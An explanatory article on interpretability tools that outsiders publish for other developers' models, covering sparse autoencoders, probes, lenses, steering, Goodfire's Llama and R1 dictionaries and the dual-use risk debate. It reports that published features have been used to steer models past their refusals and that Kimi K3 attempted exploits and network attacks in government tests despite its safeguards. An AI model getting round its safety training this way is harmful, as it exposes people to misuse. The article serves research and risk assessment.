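# Interpretability tools that outsiders publish for other developers' AI models

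## What outsiders publish and how the tools are made

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained AI model does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model computes hundreds of thousands of these numbers for even a short question, and a person can learn almost nothing from any one of them. Researchers therefore build tools, usually much smaller than the model, that translate the numbers into labelled concepts or ranked words. Some of these tools can also change the model's behaviour by altering the numbers while it runs.

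A third-party release is an interpretability tool that someone publishes for a model they neither built nor control, called the target model. University groups, start-ups, individual researchers and rival AI companies all make third-party releases. Auditors who do not work for the developer often have no other way to look inside the model, so it matters how accurate these tools are and who is responsible when they are wrong.

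An outsider needs access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, to make a tool for it. Anyone can download open weights. Developers release gated weights only to people who have accepted their terms or been approved. Closed weights stay on the developer's machines, so outsiders can only send the model text and get text back.

### What a tool reads

Suppose someone asks Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose weights Google has published, "Who wrote A Midsummer Night's Dream?" The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 2,304 numbers. Each list then passes through 26 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its state at one layer for one token an activation. After the last layer,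 the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to pick the next token. If the question is ten tokens long, the residual stream has 260 activations, or just under 600,000 numbers.

A tool typically reads one activation at a time, such as the one after layer 12 at the last token. By that point the model may have combined the words of the title. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) use the same play as an example in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, and suggest that a model answering a question about it might draw on concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature. None of the 2,304 numbers represents Shakespeare alone, since each one rises and falls for many unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model needs more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores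 each concept as a direction (a particular pattern spread over many of the numbers), with the directions overlapping. A useful tool has to recover these directions to identify the concepts.

### Dictionaries

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the commonest tool for doing this. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active entries from a long list and then rebuilds the activation from those entries. Researchers also call it a dictionary. If h is the activation, then

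z = E(h) and ĥ = D(z),

where E is the encoder, z is the long list, D is the decoder and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Both halves are simple. In the version that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained at Google DeepMind, they are

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. The function σ sets each entry to zero if it is below that entry's own learned threshold. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The rebuilt activation is therefore a constant plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active.

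Two aims pull against each other in training. The dictionary should rebuild the activation accurately, and it should use few features to do so. Lieberum and colleagues minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

in which the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the entries of z that are not zero. The average of that count over many tokens is L0, the standard measure of sparsity. The coefficient λ sets the price of each active feature. With no price at all, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, a dictionary could reproduce activations without separating anything in them. A high price gives short lists that a person can read, but information goes missing from the rebuilt activation. There is no correct setting. For its later Gemma 3 models Google trained dictionaries with L0 in three ranges (10–20, 30–60 and 90–150), and Google DeepMind's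 *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the middle range to most users.

Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Early dictionaries penalised the total size of the active entries, whereas Lieberum and colleagues penalise the number of them. "TopK" dictionaries keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero. Many public releases have these design names in their titles, and the names mostly describe how the maker handled the same trade-off between L0 and error.

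Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an entry in a public catalogue of such tools, gives measurements for a Google dictionary trained on the same layer-12 activations as in the example above. The dictionary has 16,384 features, about seven for every number in the activation, and on average 80 of them are active at once. The rebuilt activations capture 75% of the variance in the originals. When they replace the real ones inside the running model, its prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) rises from 2.94 to 3.05, compared with 12.44 when the activations are removed altogether. The measure known as loss recovered is calculated from these three numbers. The model therefore predicts text almost as well as before, even though a quarter of the variance is lost. It is not obvious which of these two facts should matter more to a user, and Lieberum and colleagues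 wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

### Probes, lenses and steering

A probe is an older and much cheaper tool. It is a simple classifier that detects one property, for instance whether a statement is false. A linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the property is present, w is a list of weights as long as the activation, and b is a constant. To train one, a researcher collects true and false statements, records the model's activation for each, and fits w and b so that p comes out high for the false ones. The labels have to exist beforehand, and an online course chapter from Bau Lab, a university research group, makes the further objection that a probe's results may not reflect what the model does internally in its own task. A property can be legible in an activation without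 the model making any use of it.

A dictionary's main attraction is that it needs no labels for training, so it may reveal properties nobody thought to look for. It adds less when the property is known in advance. Neuronpedia reports a comparison for the same Gemma dictionary on eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as identifying news topics and the sentiment of product reviews. A probe limited to the single best number from the raw activation was right 65% of the time, and one limited to the single best dictionary feature was right 76% of the time. When probes could use all the numbers or features, accuracy was 95% with the raw activation and 96% with the dictionary. This means the dictionary concentrated the information into fewer features but added hardly any.

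Lenses turn a mid-layer activation into a ranked list of words. The first of them, the logit lens, appeared in a pseudonymous blog post in 2020, and it requires no training. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a half-finished activation has the same format as a finished one, and one can simply apply the model's own last step early:

logit lens: softmax(W_U h)

Here W_U is the matrix with which the model scores its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. In the Shakespeare example the lens would give the words the model would favour if it had to stop at layer 12. On many models the early layers yield nonsense, presumably because the model has not yet put its information into the form that W_U expects. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small translation at each layer,

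tuned lens: softmax(W_U(A h + b)),

where A and b are different for each layer and the model itself stays frozen while they are trained. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, in which the tuned lens was more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens. On one passage the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the model GPT-Neo-2.7B, and the tuned lens did. Two newer tools from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, have the same general purpose: the Jacobian lens, which also produces ranked words, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which produce whole sentences.

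Steering means changing a model's behavior by changing its activations while it runs. Hussein and colleagues explain that to steer with a dictionary, one raises or lowers a chosen feature in z, decodes the altered list, and replaces the original activation with the result.

### What a maker needs

The maker of a dictionary needs the model's weights in order to run the model and record its activations, because an ordinary chat service returns only text. The maker also needs text to run through the model, computing time and a way to label the features.

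Lieberum and colleagues drew on the same distribution of text that Google had used to train an earlier Gemma model. Outsiders normally have no access to such text, so they use public collections, which are easy to find. Han (2024), in *Llama-3-8B SAEs (layer 25, Post-MLP Residual Stream)*, used 500 million tokens of the OpenWebText corpus to train a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Google used 8 billion tokens for dictionaries of that size.

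Computing time can be the main obstacle. Gemma Scope, the set of dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues made for Google's Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). It took this much because the team covered every layer and sublayer of two models, with over 400 dictionaries in the main release and over 2,000 counting the versions at different levels of sparsity. Outsiders mostly cover a single layer somewhere in the middle of a model. The cloud company Modal donated the computing time for two dictionaries for small Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Lin and Chanin (2026) in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. They also mention a contributor who trained early versions of an NLA for a small Gemma model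 on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. For experiments on models too large for a researcher's own machines, *NNsight and NDIF* presents a shared service that runs the models remotely and gives access to their internals.

A newly trained dictionary is a list of thousands of numbered directions without labels. The common way to label a feature is to collect the passages on which it is most active and ask an ordinary language model what they have in common. For feature 14235 in a dictionary that researchers at Fudan University made for Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote "mentions of the word 'head' in various forms", which Neuronpedia displays as the explanation. Another method, which Shu and colleagues describe, lists the output words that a feature's direction promotes most, much as the logit lens does for a whole activation. Lin and Chanin (2026) note in *Natural Language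 Autoencoders* that labelling with a leading model is expensive, that checking the labels costs even more, and that the result depends on the wording of the prompt and the data the labelling model receives. A label is therefore a second model's guess about a pattern in some examples, and anyone who searches a dictionary by keyword is searching these guesses.

Outsiders do not need the developer's consent to make a tool for a model with open weights. They download the model, run it on their own or rented machines and upload the finished tool without involving the developer, though a licence may attach conditions to what they publish. If the weights are gated, they must first accept terms or get approval. Outsiders cannot make these tools for models with closed weights.

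### Who makes them, and for which models

Some developers make tools for their own models. Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope and then Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models. Alibaba made Qwen-Scope for its Qwen models.

A partner works on a model with its developer's agreement, as Neuronpedia did for Gemma Scope 2. Google trained the dictionaries, and Neuronpedia built the public pages and labels for more than 64 million features. That work was still under way in January 2026, according to Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*.

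An outsider has no such agreement, and only an outsider's tool is a third-party release. The same company can be the developer of one model and an outsider to another. OpenAI was the developer when it published a dictionary for its own GPT-2 Small. Anthropic is an outsider whenever it publishes tools for Llama or Gemma. It has also worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration that uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Both are outsiders in that case, because Neuronpedia's partner is Anthropic and the model is Meta's.

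Three public resources give an idea of how far the practice has spread. Neuronpedia, which the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin created, lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other directions, see the passages that activate them, and steer models from a web browser. It belongs to Decode Research, as does SAELens, a free software library for training dictionaries. SAELens also lists published dictionaries that users can load in a few lines of code. Many makers upload their files to Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models.

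On 14 October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 35 releases. The target model's own developer had made five, named outsiders had made 28, and two were anonymous because they were under peer review. A few of the 28 are not strictly trained tools, such as a benchmark and a viewer for one part of the model. Anthropic and its fellowship programme made five of the 28. David Chanin, the main developer of SAELens, also made five under his own name. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made three, and most other makers have one or two each.

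The same catalogue listed 40 target models. The table also includes a narrower count, the 14 dictionaries that Lin and Chanin announced as new in May and June 2026.

| Developer of the target model | Target models, 14 October 2026 | New dictionaries by the developer, May–June 2026 | New dictionaries by outsiders, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | 0 |
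| OpenAI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Allen AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EleutherAI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 3 | 11 |

Three people made the eleven outside dictionaries. Chanin made six with Neuronpedia's parent organisation, Adam Karvonen made four and Bartosz Cywiński made one. Each covers a single layer. The developers' releases are far larger. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists 128 dictionaries from Alibaba, two with different sparsity for each of the model's 64 layers, and its *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* page lists another 96. Outsiders clearly lead in number of releases, but developers have probably published more dictionaries. Outsiders mainly add coverage of more models. For example, Google's own dictionaries in the catalogue stop at Gemma 3, and Chanin made the ones for Gemma 4.

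All these counts are too low. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had six tools on its Hugging Face page in September 2026, including one for an image generator and one for Evo 2, a DNA model. Neuronpedia's October list has only one Goodfire release. Some older work is also missing. Han's dictionary for Llama 3 8B once had pages on Neuronpedia, but the list no longer includes that model.

The target models have also grown. At least 21 of the 35 items on Neuronpedia's Hugging Face account in June 2026 were files from 2024 for GPT-2 Small, a model that was already old and tiny by then. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced outsiders' dictionaries for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. However, the 40 target models in the October 2026 list include no Claude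 or Gemini models, and none of the three from OpenAI is a GPT model that the company sells.

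## Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama and DeepSeek R1, and what was held back

Goodfire published dictionaries for two of Meta's Llama models in January 2025 and for DeepSeek's R1 that April. It removed the features it considered harmful from the Llama dictionaries before publishing them, but offered to show those features to safety researchers who asked. Other dictionary makers also have to decide whether to withhold features, because a feature that helps an auditor find bad behaviour may also help someone else produce it.

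### The Llama dictionaries

Goodfire began in September 2024 with a demonstration, a chat interface in which visitors could turn features of Llama 3 8B up and down. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how the company trained the dictionary behind it. Goodfire used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. It also tried ordinary web text, which gave interesting features that worked less well in chat. Goodfire thinks this is because a chat model's behaviour depends heavily on special tokens found only in chats. Mixing several kinds of text produced a wider range of features but also more "dead" ones, which never or hardly ever activate. Goodfire's impression was that the mixed dictionaries were much less suitable for steering.

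The January 2025 release kept the chat data and moved to newer models. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the 8B dictionary reads layer 19 and has an L0 of 91. The 70B dictionary reads layer 50 and has an L0 of 121, compared with 80 for the Gemma dictionary described earlier. On the 70B dictionary's model card, Goodfire suggests using the dictionary for steering, classification and defending against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The card also binds users to Meta's licence.

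Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that steering works better with smaller and sparser dictionaries than people usually train, placed around the middle of the model. Goodfire expects classification to benefit from larger dictionaries at early or late layers. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is representing some property is doing classification, so a dictionary that suits a steering product may not suit the auditor.

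### Steering, and what it did to the facts

When Goodfire steers with a dictionary, it writes the activation h as

h = D(z) + ε,

where ε is everything that the reconstruction D(z) misses. After changing one entry of z to get a new list z′, it adds the same ε back:

h′ = D(z′) + ε = h + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ.

Here j is the index of the changed feature and dⱼ is its direction. The second equality holds because the decoder only adds up directions and a constant, so the unchanged terms cancel. Steering with one feature therefore means adding a multiple of its direction to the activation. Unlike replacing the activation with the dictionary's imperfect copy, this preserves whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

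Some features steered Llama 3 8B reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suspects that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer captures only part of them. It also found many near-copies of the same feature. Strengthening one copy was normally enough to bring out a behaviour, but Goodfire frequently had to weaken more than one to prevent it.

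Goodfire published a small test of the 70B model in which it asked about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing a feature for talking like a pirate. Anthropic's model Claude scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well they showed the desired behaviour. At a steering strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared. At about 0.5, the style changed completely and the score jumped. Accuracy declined more gradually. At 0.6, most of the facts were still correct, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many were false, and the model gave measurements in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude still gave a high score.

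Claude missed the errors because Goodfire had not asked it to check facts, as the company acknowledges. Goodfire thinks a separate question about accuracy would probably fix this. But it had judged its January dictionaries in much the same way, when it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score steered answers from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance to the task. A steered model could score well on that test and still get facts wrong. Goodfire says nobody knows how steering damages factual recall, and a test of one feature and one question is too small to establish how common the problem is, but an auditor should still expect side effects. If a steered model says something false, the feature may represent falsehood, or the steering may have been too strong.

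### DeepSeek R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the larger Llama. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduces two dictionaries for R1, which the company described as the first public ones for a reasoning model or for any model of that size. Goodfire trained one on its own collection of general reasoning problems and the other on OpenR1-Math, a public set of mathematical reasoning. The maths dictionary in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* has 28,672 features, four for every number in R1's activations, and uses 128 of them at a time. Some features in the general dictionary correspond to steps in reasoning, such as backtracking.

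Few independent researchers can run a model this large, so Goodfire also uploaded searchable databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. People can use these to study the features without running R1, but applying the features to a new conversation still requires R1's activations. Goodfire first uploaded an incorrect version of one dictionary and replaced it on 17 April, two days after the announcement.

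Goodfire usually begins steering other models at the first token of the answer, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in training that R1 treats them almost as part of the user's prompt. R1's activations provide some support for this. Models usually have a few tokens with exceptionally large activations at the start of a response, but in R1 these came towards the end of the "Okay, so…" phrase.

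Steering strength also had an odd effect on R1. Pushing a feature too far usually makes a model fixate on the concept and then produce nonsense. With some R1 features, Goodfire saw the model return to its original behaviour first and become incoherent only at still higher strengths. In one example, a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened R1's thinking about the meaning of life. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that reasoning models have learned to correct course when their internal state is badly disturbed, much as they backtrack from a failed line of argument. The company had not studied either effect systematically.

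Both findings matter to anyone who uses such a dictionary to test a suspicion about a model. If an auditor strengthens a feature that seems related to deception and the model's behavior doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant, or the auditor may have started a few tokens too early or strengthened it too much. A negative result is weak evidence until the auditor has tried different starting points and strengths.

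### Removing features before release

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and about 3.5% from its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. Both figures include dead features, which were removed because they were useless, so they can't be used to count the harmful features or to conclude that the smaller model had more of them. Goodfire also removed features for what it describes as harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. Most of this material related to graphic descriptions of crimes, which had entered the dictionaries through the chat data. Safety researchers could email Goodfire to request the deleted features, and the company said it would evaluate each request carefully.

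Goodfire announced no removal for R1, perhaps because maths and reasoning problems presumably contain less of this material than real chats do.

Deleting a feature does nothing to the target model. In the design that Goodfire described in 2024, the encoder computes each feature separately, so deleting feature j leaves the others as they were. Its contribution zⱼdⱼ just moves from the reconstruction into the error:

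h = [D(z) − zⱼdⱼ] + [ε + zⱼdⱼ].

The sum is the same as before, and Llama gives the same answers with the reduced dictionary attached as with the full one, but the user can no longer select that direction through the dictionary. Even that is uncertain, because the filter has to catch all the near-copies mentioned above. The labels may also be wrong. Goodfire had Claude write them and found that it did poorly on many of the most influential features. These often activate on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude described the token rather than the information stored there. A filter that relies on labels would miss a harmful feature with a harmless-sounding label.

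The larger weakness is that anyone with the model's weights can train a new dictionary and leave every feature in. Goodfire's 2024 post gives the layer, the text and the training objective of its first dictionary. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a study of how to control a model's behaviour, trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B with a public recipe and 500 million tokens, and used it only for a side analysis. The maker of *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, a dictionary of 65,536 features for a Qwen model of the same size, used about 100 million tokens in July 2026. Larger models need more computing power, but *Your LLM, Your Style* was able to run a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a single data-centre graphics card. Goodfire needed its own custom software for R1. Few people could have repeated that training, so removing features would have been a more serious obstacle there than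 for the Llama models.

A new dictionary will not necessarily contain the feature that someone has lost. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared three dictionaries trained on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The dictionaries differed only in their random starting point. For each of a set of known biological concepts, they picked the best-matching feature in one dictionary and looked for it in the other two. Features for types of amino acid, the building blocks of proteins, recurred in both 56% of the time. Features for the functions of parts of a protein did so 15% of the time. If Llama dictionaries behave similarly, a person looking for one unusual feature might have to train several. Someone who already knows what to look for can instead collect labelled examples and train a probe without a dictionary.

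Removing features was a real barrier on Goodfire's own website, where visitors had no access to the weights and the company also filtered what they typed and what the model answered. In a downloadable file, removal mainly spares users from coming across graphic material and adds some work for people who would misuse a ready-made feature but would not train a dictionary to get it. It also gives the company a chance to ask who wants the rest and why. A maker who prefers not to delete anything can rely on a request instead, as Alibaba does with the usage warning on Qwen-Scope, but a warning adds no work for anyone who ignores it.

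Much of the burden of these deletions falls on auditors. Someone who wants to know how Llama represents violent crime needs the features that Goodfire deleted. If a search of the public dictionary finds nothing on the subject, that is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. The auditor has to know about the removal, and then either ask Goodfire for permission or train a replacement.

### Do these releases add risk?

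People have used published features and directions to weaken models' refusals of harmful requests. Goodfire anticipated this in 2024, when it wrote that steering could elicit "jailbreaks and additional capabilities", and presented this as a benefit for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The same file of features can also be used to make a model harder to jailbreak, so its publisher cannot allow one use without the other. When Goodfire launched its hosted service, it described a version of Llama that detected signs of a jailbreak and then turned up a feature for refusal, which Goodfire said made the model much more resistant.

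Goodfire nevertheless thought that it could publish safely. Its argument, from December 2024, is short, and one step has to be filled in:

1. A dictionary makes a model easier to read and control, but does not give it knowledge or skills that it lacks.
2. The leading open models are not capable enough to make much difference to risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion.
3. Therefore, publishing dictionaries for them does not meaningfully increase those risks.

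Goodfire stated the second and third steps. The first is an assumption that the argument seems to need, and it is mostly plausible for a language model. "Additional capabilities" is best read as abilities that a model already has but does not normally show. Ordinary tests can therefore underestimate what a steered model will do, so the second step has to hold for the model at its most capable. The second step is also a claim about a particular time. Goodfire recognised this and promised to develop safety evaluations as its work grew, as the basis for a "Responsible Scaling Plan". Its R1 announcement four months later included no such evaluation.

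Another defence, which applies even if the model is not weak, compares what people can do with the tool to what they could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this comparison for open models. It uses the term marginal risk for how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a model adds very little risk if its capabilities are already cheap and available elsewhere. The same test can be applied to a dictionary by counting the target model's weights among the things people already have. Anyone who had downloaded Llama 3.3 70B could retrain it on new examples or make a dictionary for it before Goodfire published anything. By this standard, Goodfire saved people time and money but gave them little that they could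 not have produced themselves.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this test. Small increases in marginal risk can add up over time, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A long series of tools could therefore each pass the test and together make misuse much easier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm may follow later, and that most evaluations do not make the comparison systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) considers it unclear how much extra risk open models pose even compared with closed ones. If researchers cannot yet answer that question for whole models, they probably cannot give a confident figure for a tool.

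By 2026, the second step of Goodfire's argument had become doubtful for the strongest open models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the Chinese open model's general capabilities as equal to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It rates the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on individual hacking skills and on attacks against simulated networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the two models were four to five months behind the best closed ones on the individual skills, compared with a gap of six to ten months at the start of 2025.

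The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none. Moonshot has since published the weights.

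Goodfire had named biology, not hacking, and the evidence on biology is less direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. That finding is about AI models in general, including closed ones. But the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that open models are less than a year behind closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so it would be unwise to assume that open models are harmless in biology.

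Goodfire's claim still looks reasonable for the two Llama models it was written about, which are no more capable than they were in 2024, but it does not carry over to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Anyone who publishes a dictionary for models like these has to rely on comparing what it enables with what people can already do. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the government tests. Because the model hardly refuses, a tool that weakens its refusals adds little. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, so very few people could train a dictionary for it themselves. That makes a finished one more valuable to a would-be attacker.

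The question may not stay hypothetical for long, although Neuronpedia's October 2026 catalogue included no models from Moonshot or Z.ai. If developers learn to build safeguards that survive retraining, the balance will change again, because a tool that finds a way around them would give people something the weights alone do not. A tool's maker could measure that difference before publishing by having two groups of testers attempt the same tasks under controlled conditions, one with only the weights and the other with the dictionary as well, and comparing how far each group got.

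### Protein and genome models

The assumption that a dictionary adds no knowledge is weakest for models of biology. A person can ask Llama a question and read its answer, but a protein model takes in and produces sequences or three-dimensional structures, and much of what it has learned is hidden even from an expert who has the weights. Labelled features put some of this into words, which makes the tools attractive to biologists. A dictionary might therefore add more to the weights of a biology model than to those of a language model.

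*InterPLM* (2024) was an early example. Its researchers trained dictionaries for all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a model that treats a protein's amino acids somewhat like the words of a sentence. They found many more recognisable biological concepts in the features than in the model's individual numbers, and they used labelled features to suggest entries missing from protein databases. They could also steer the model by changing a feature at some positions in a protein, which altered its predictions at others. Later dictionaries are larger and have more detailed labels. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary for a protein model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 of the dictionary's features, including 2,984 for places where other molecules bind. The same reasoning applies to Goodfire's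 dictionary for Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model.

Jedryszek and Crook mainly aimed to make labelling cheaper by choosing which features to examine. One of their filters cut the evaluations needed per interpretable feature by a factor of 4.4. They warn that cheaper labelling could help people find harmful features in other models. They judged their own work's direct risk to be low because the patterns they had found were already well known, and a search of their labels for anything related to pathogens found nothing.

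Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, deliberately looked for such features in order to detect when a protein-design model is working on something dangerous. They trained dictionaries for RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts their structure. They then compared activations for 275 hazardous proteins with activations for 275 harmless ones of similar length. The best single feature in the design model scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They released the dictionaries with a catalogue of the hazard-related features.

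Goodfire's policy for Llama would have removed the features in this catalogue, but a screening tool needs them. Publishing them could help developers of protein models monitor designs as the model produces them, whereas existing screens only examine the finished sequence. However, a list of directions associated with toxins might also help someone steer a model towards producing one.

So far there is not much evidence that it would. In Yu and Olson's preliminary experiments, steering did not change how dangerous an automated classifier rated the resulting proteins. The dictionary's advantage for detection is also uncertain. When they kept related proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets, a probe on the design model's dictionary features scored 0.82 and a probe on its raw activations scored 0.76, but results varied by more than 0.1 between parts of the data. Anyone with the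 weights and the same protein lists could therefore do nearly as well without the dictionary. Labels for biological features can also mislead. Jedryszek and Crook checked 16 labels with testable descriptions of the biological context in which a feature activates, and existing annotations supported 11 of them.

These results come from small studies of a few models, and a failed steering experiment in June 2026 does not rule out a successful one later. Makers of biological dictionaries have more reason to test for misuse before publishing than Goodfire had with Llama. Screening the labels, as Jedryszek and Crook did, takes little effort but finds only what the labels mention.

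### Depending on one company

Goodfire's downloadable Llama dictionaries contain numbered features without labels. Goodfire offered the labels through Ember, a service launched in December 2024. Ember ran the Llama models on Goodfire's machines and let customers search for features and use them to steer the models. Its early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and two firms that test AI models, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

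By February 2026 Goodfire had withdrawn the demonstration site and the programming interface for these dictionaries. The files stayed on Hugging Face, and in August 2026 Goodfire's instructions on the 8B dictionary's card still directed readers to Ember for the labels. New users have to find labels elsewhere or pay to generate them with a language model. Two auditors who label the same file separately may give the same feature different names, which makes their findings harder to compare. The R1 release is less affected because Goodfire put the activating passages in downloadable databases.

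Goodfire now promotes Silico, a platform for people who build their own models, and as of September 2026 it had published no new dictionaries on Hugging Face since August 2025. It has also become closely involved with the leading developers. Anthropic is an investor. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times after OpenAI's AI caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes the talks as being about a possible acquisition or partnership. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire reportedly turned down the purchase.

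On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models from within the company. Goodfire's researchers are to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

None of this affects the dictionaries that people have already downloaded, but the only way to get the deleted features from Goodfire is to ask. If OpenAI had bought the company, it would have decided who could see those features, which were withheld from tools for a competitor's models.

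## Llama Scope and the question of quality

Goodfire's release included one dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. Three months earlier, in October 2024, a team at Fudan University had published 256 dictionaries for the model. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that they score well on the usual measures. Two years later, other researchers inserted these dictionaries into a running chat model. At most layers, this made the model fail more than half of the coding tasks it could otherwise do.

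### What the team trained

Each of Llama's 32 layers has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The team trained dictionaries at four places in every layer: on the residual stream after the layer, on the output of attention, on the output of the MLP, and across the MLP, where a dictionary called a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each place has one dictionary with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000, for a total of 256 dictionaries (32 × 4 × 2). The training text came from SlimPajama, a public collection that includes web pages, books and code. The team used the base model, which has only learned to continue text, rather than the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to hold conversations.

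The dictionaries use the TopK design with 50 active features per token. After training, the team replaced the fixed count with a threshold, so the number of active features varies by token while the average stays near 50. An older design needed about 150 active features to do as well.

The team measured quality on 50 million held-out tokens. At the three layers it plots in detail, the dictionaries captured between 64% and 76% of the variance. When the larger layer-15 dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activation, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.162. This means the model gave the correct next token about 15% less probability, on a geometric average (e^(−0.162) ≈ 0.85).

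The variance figures are hard to compare with other people's. He and colleagues write explained variance as

1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖²,

whereas others, including Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, divide by the squared distance from the average. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 3, activations vary around it by 1, and the dictionary's squared error is 0.4. The first formula then gives 90% and the second 60%.

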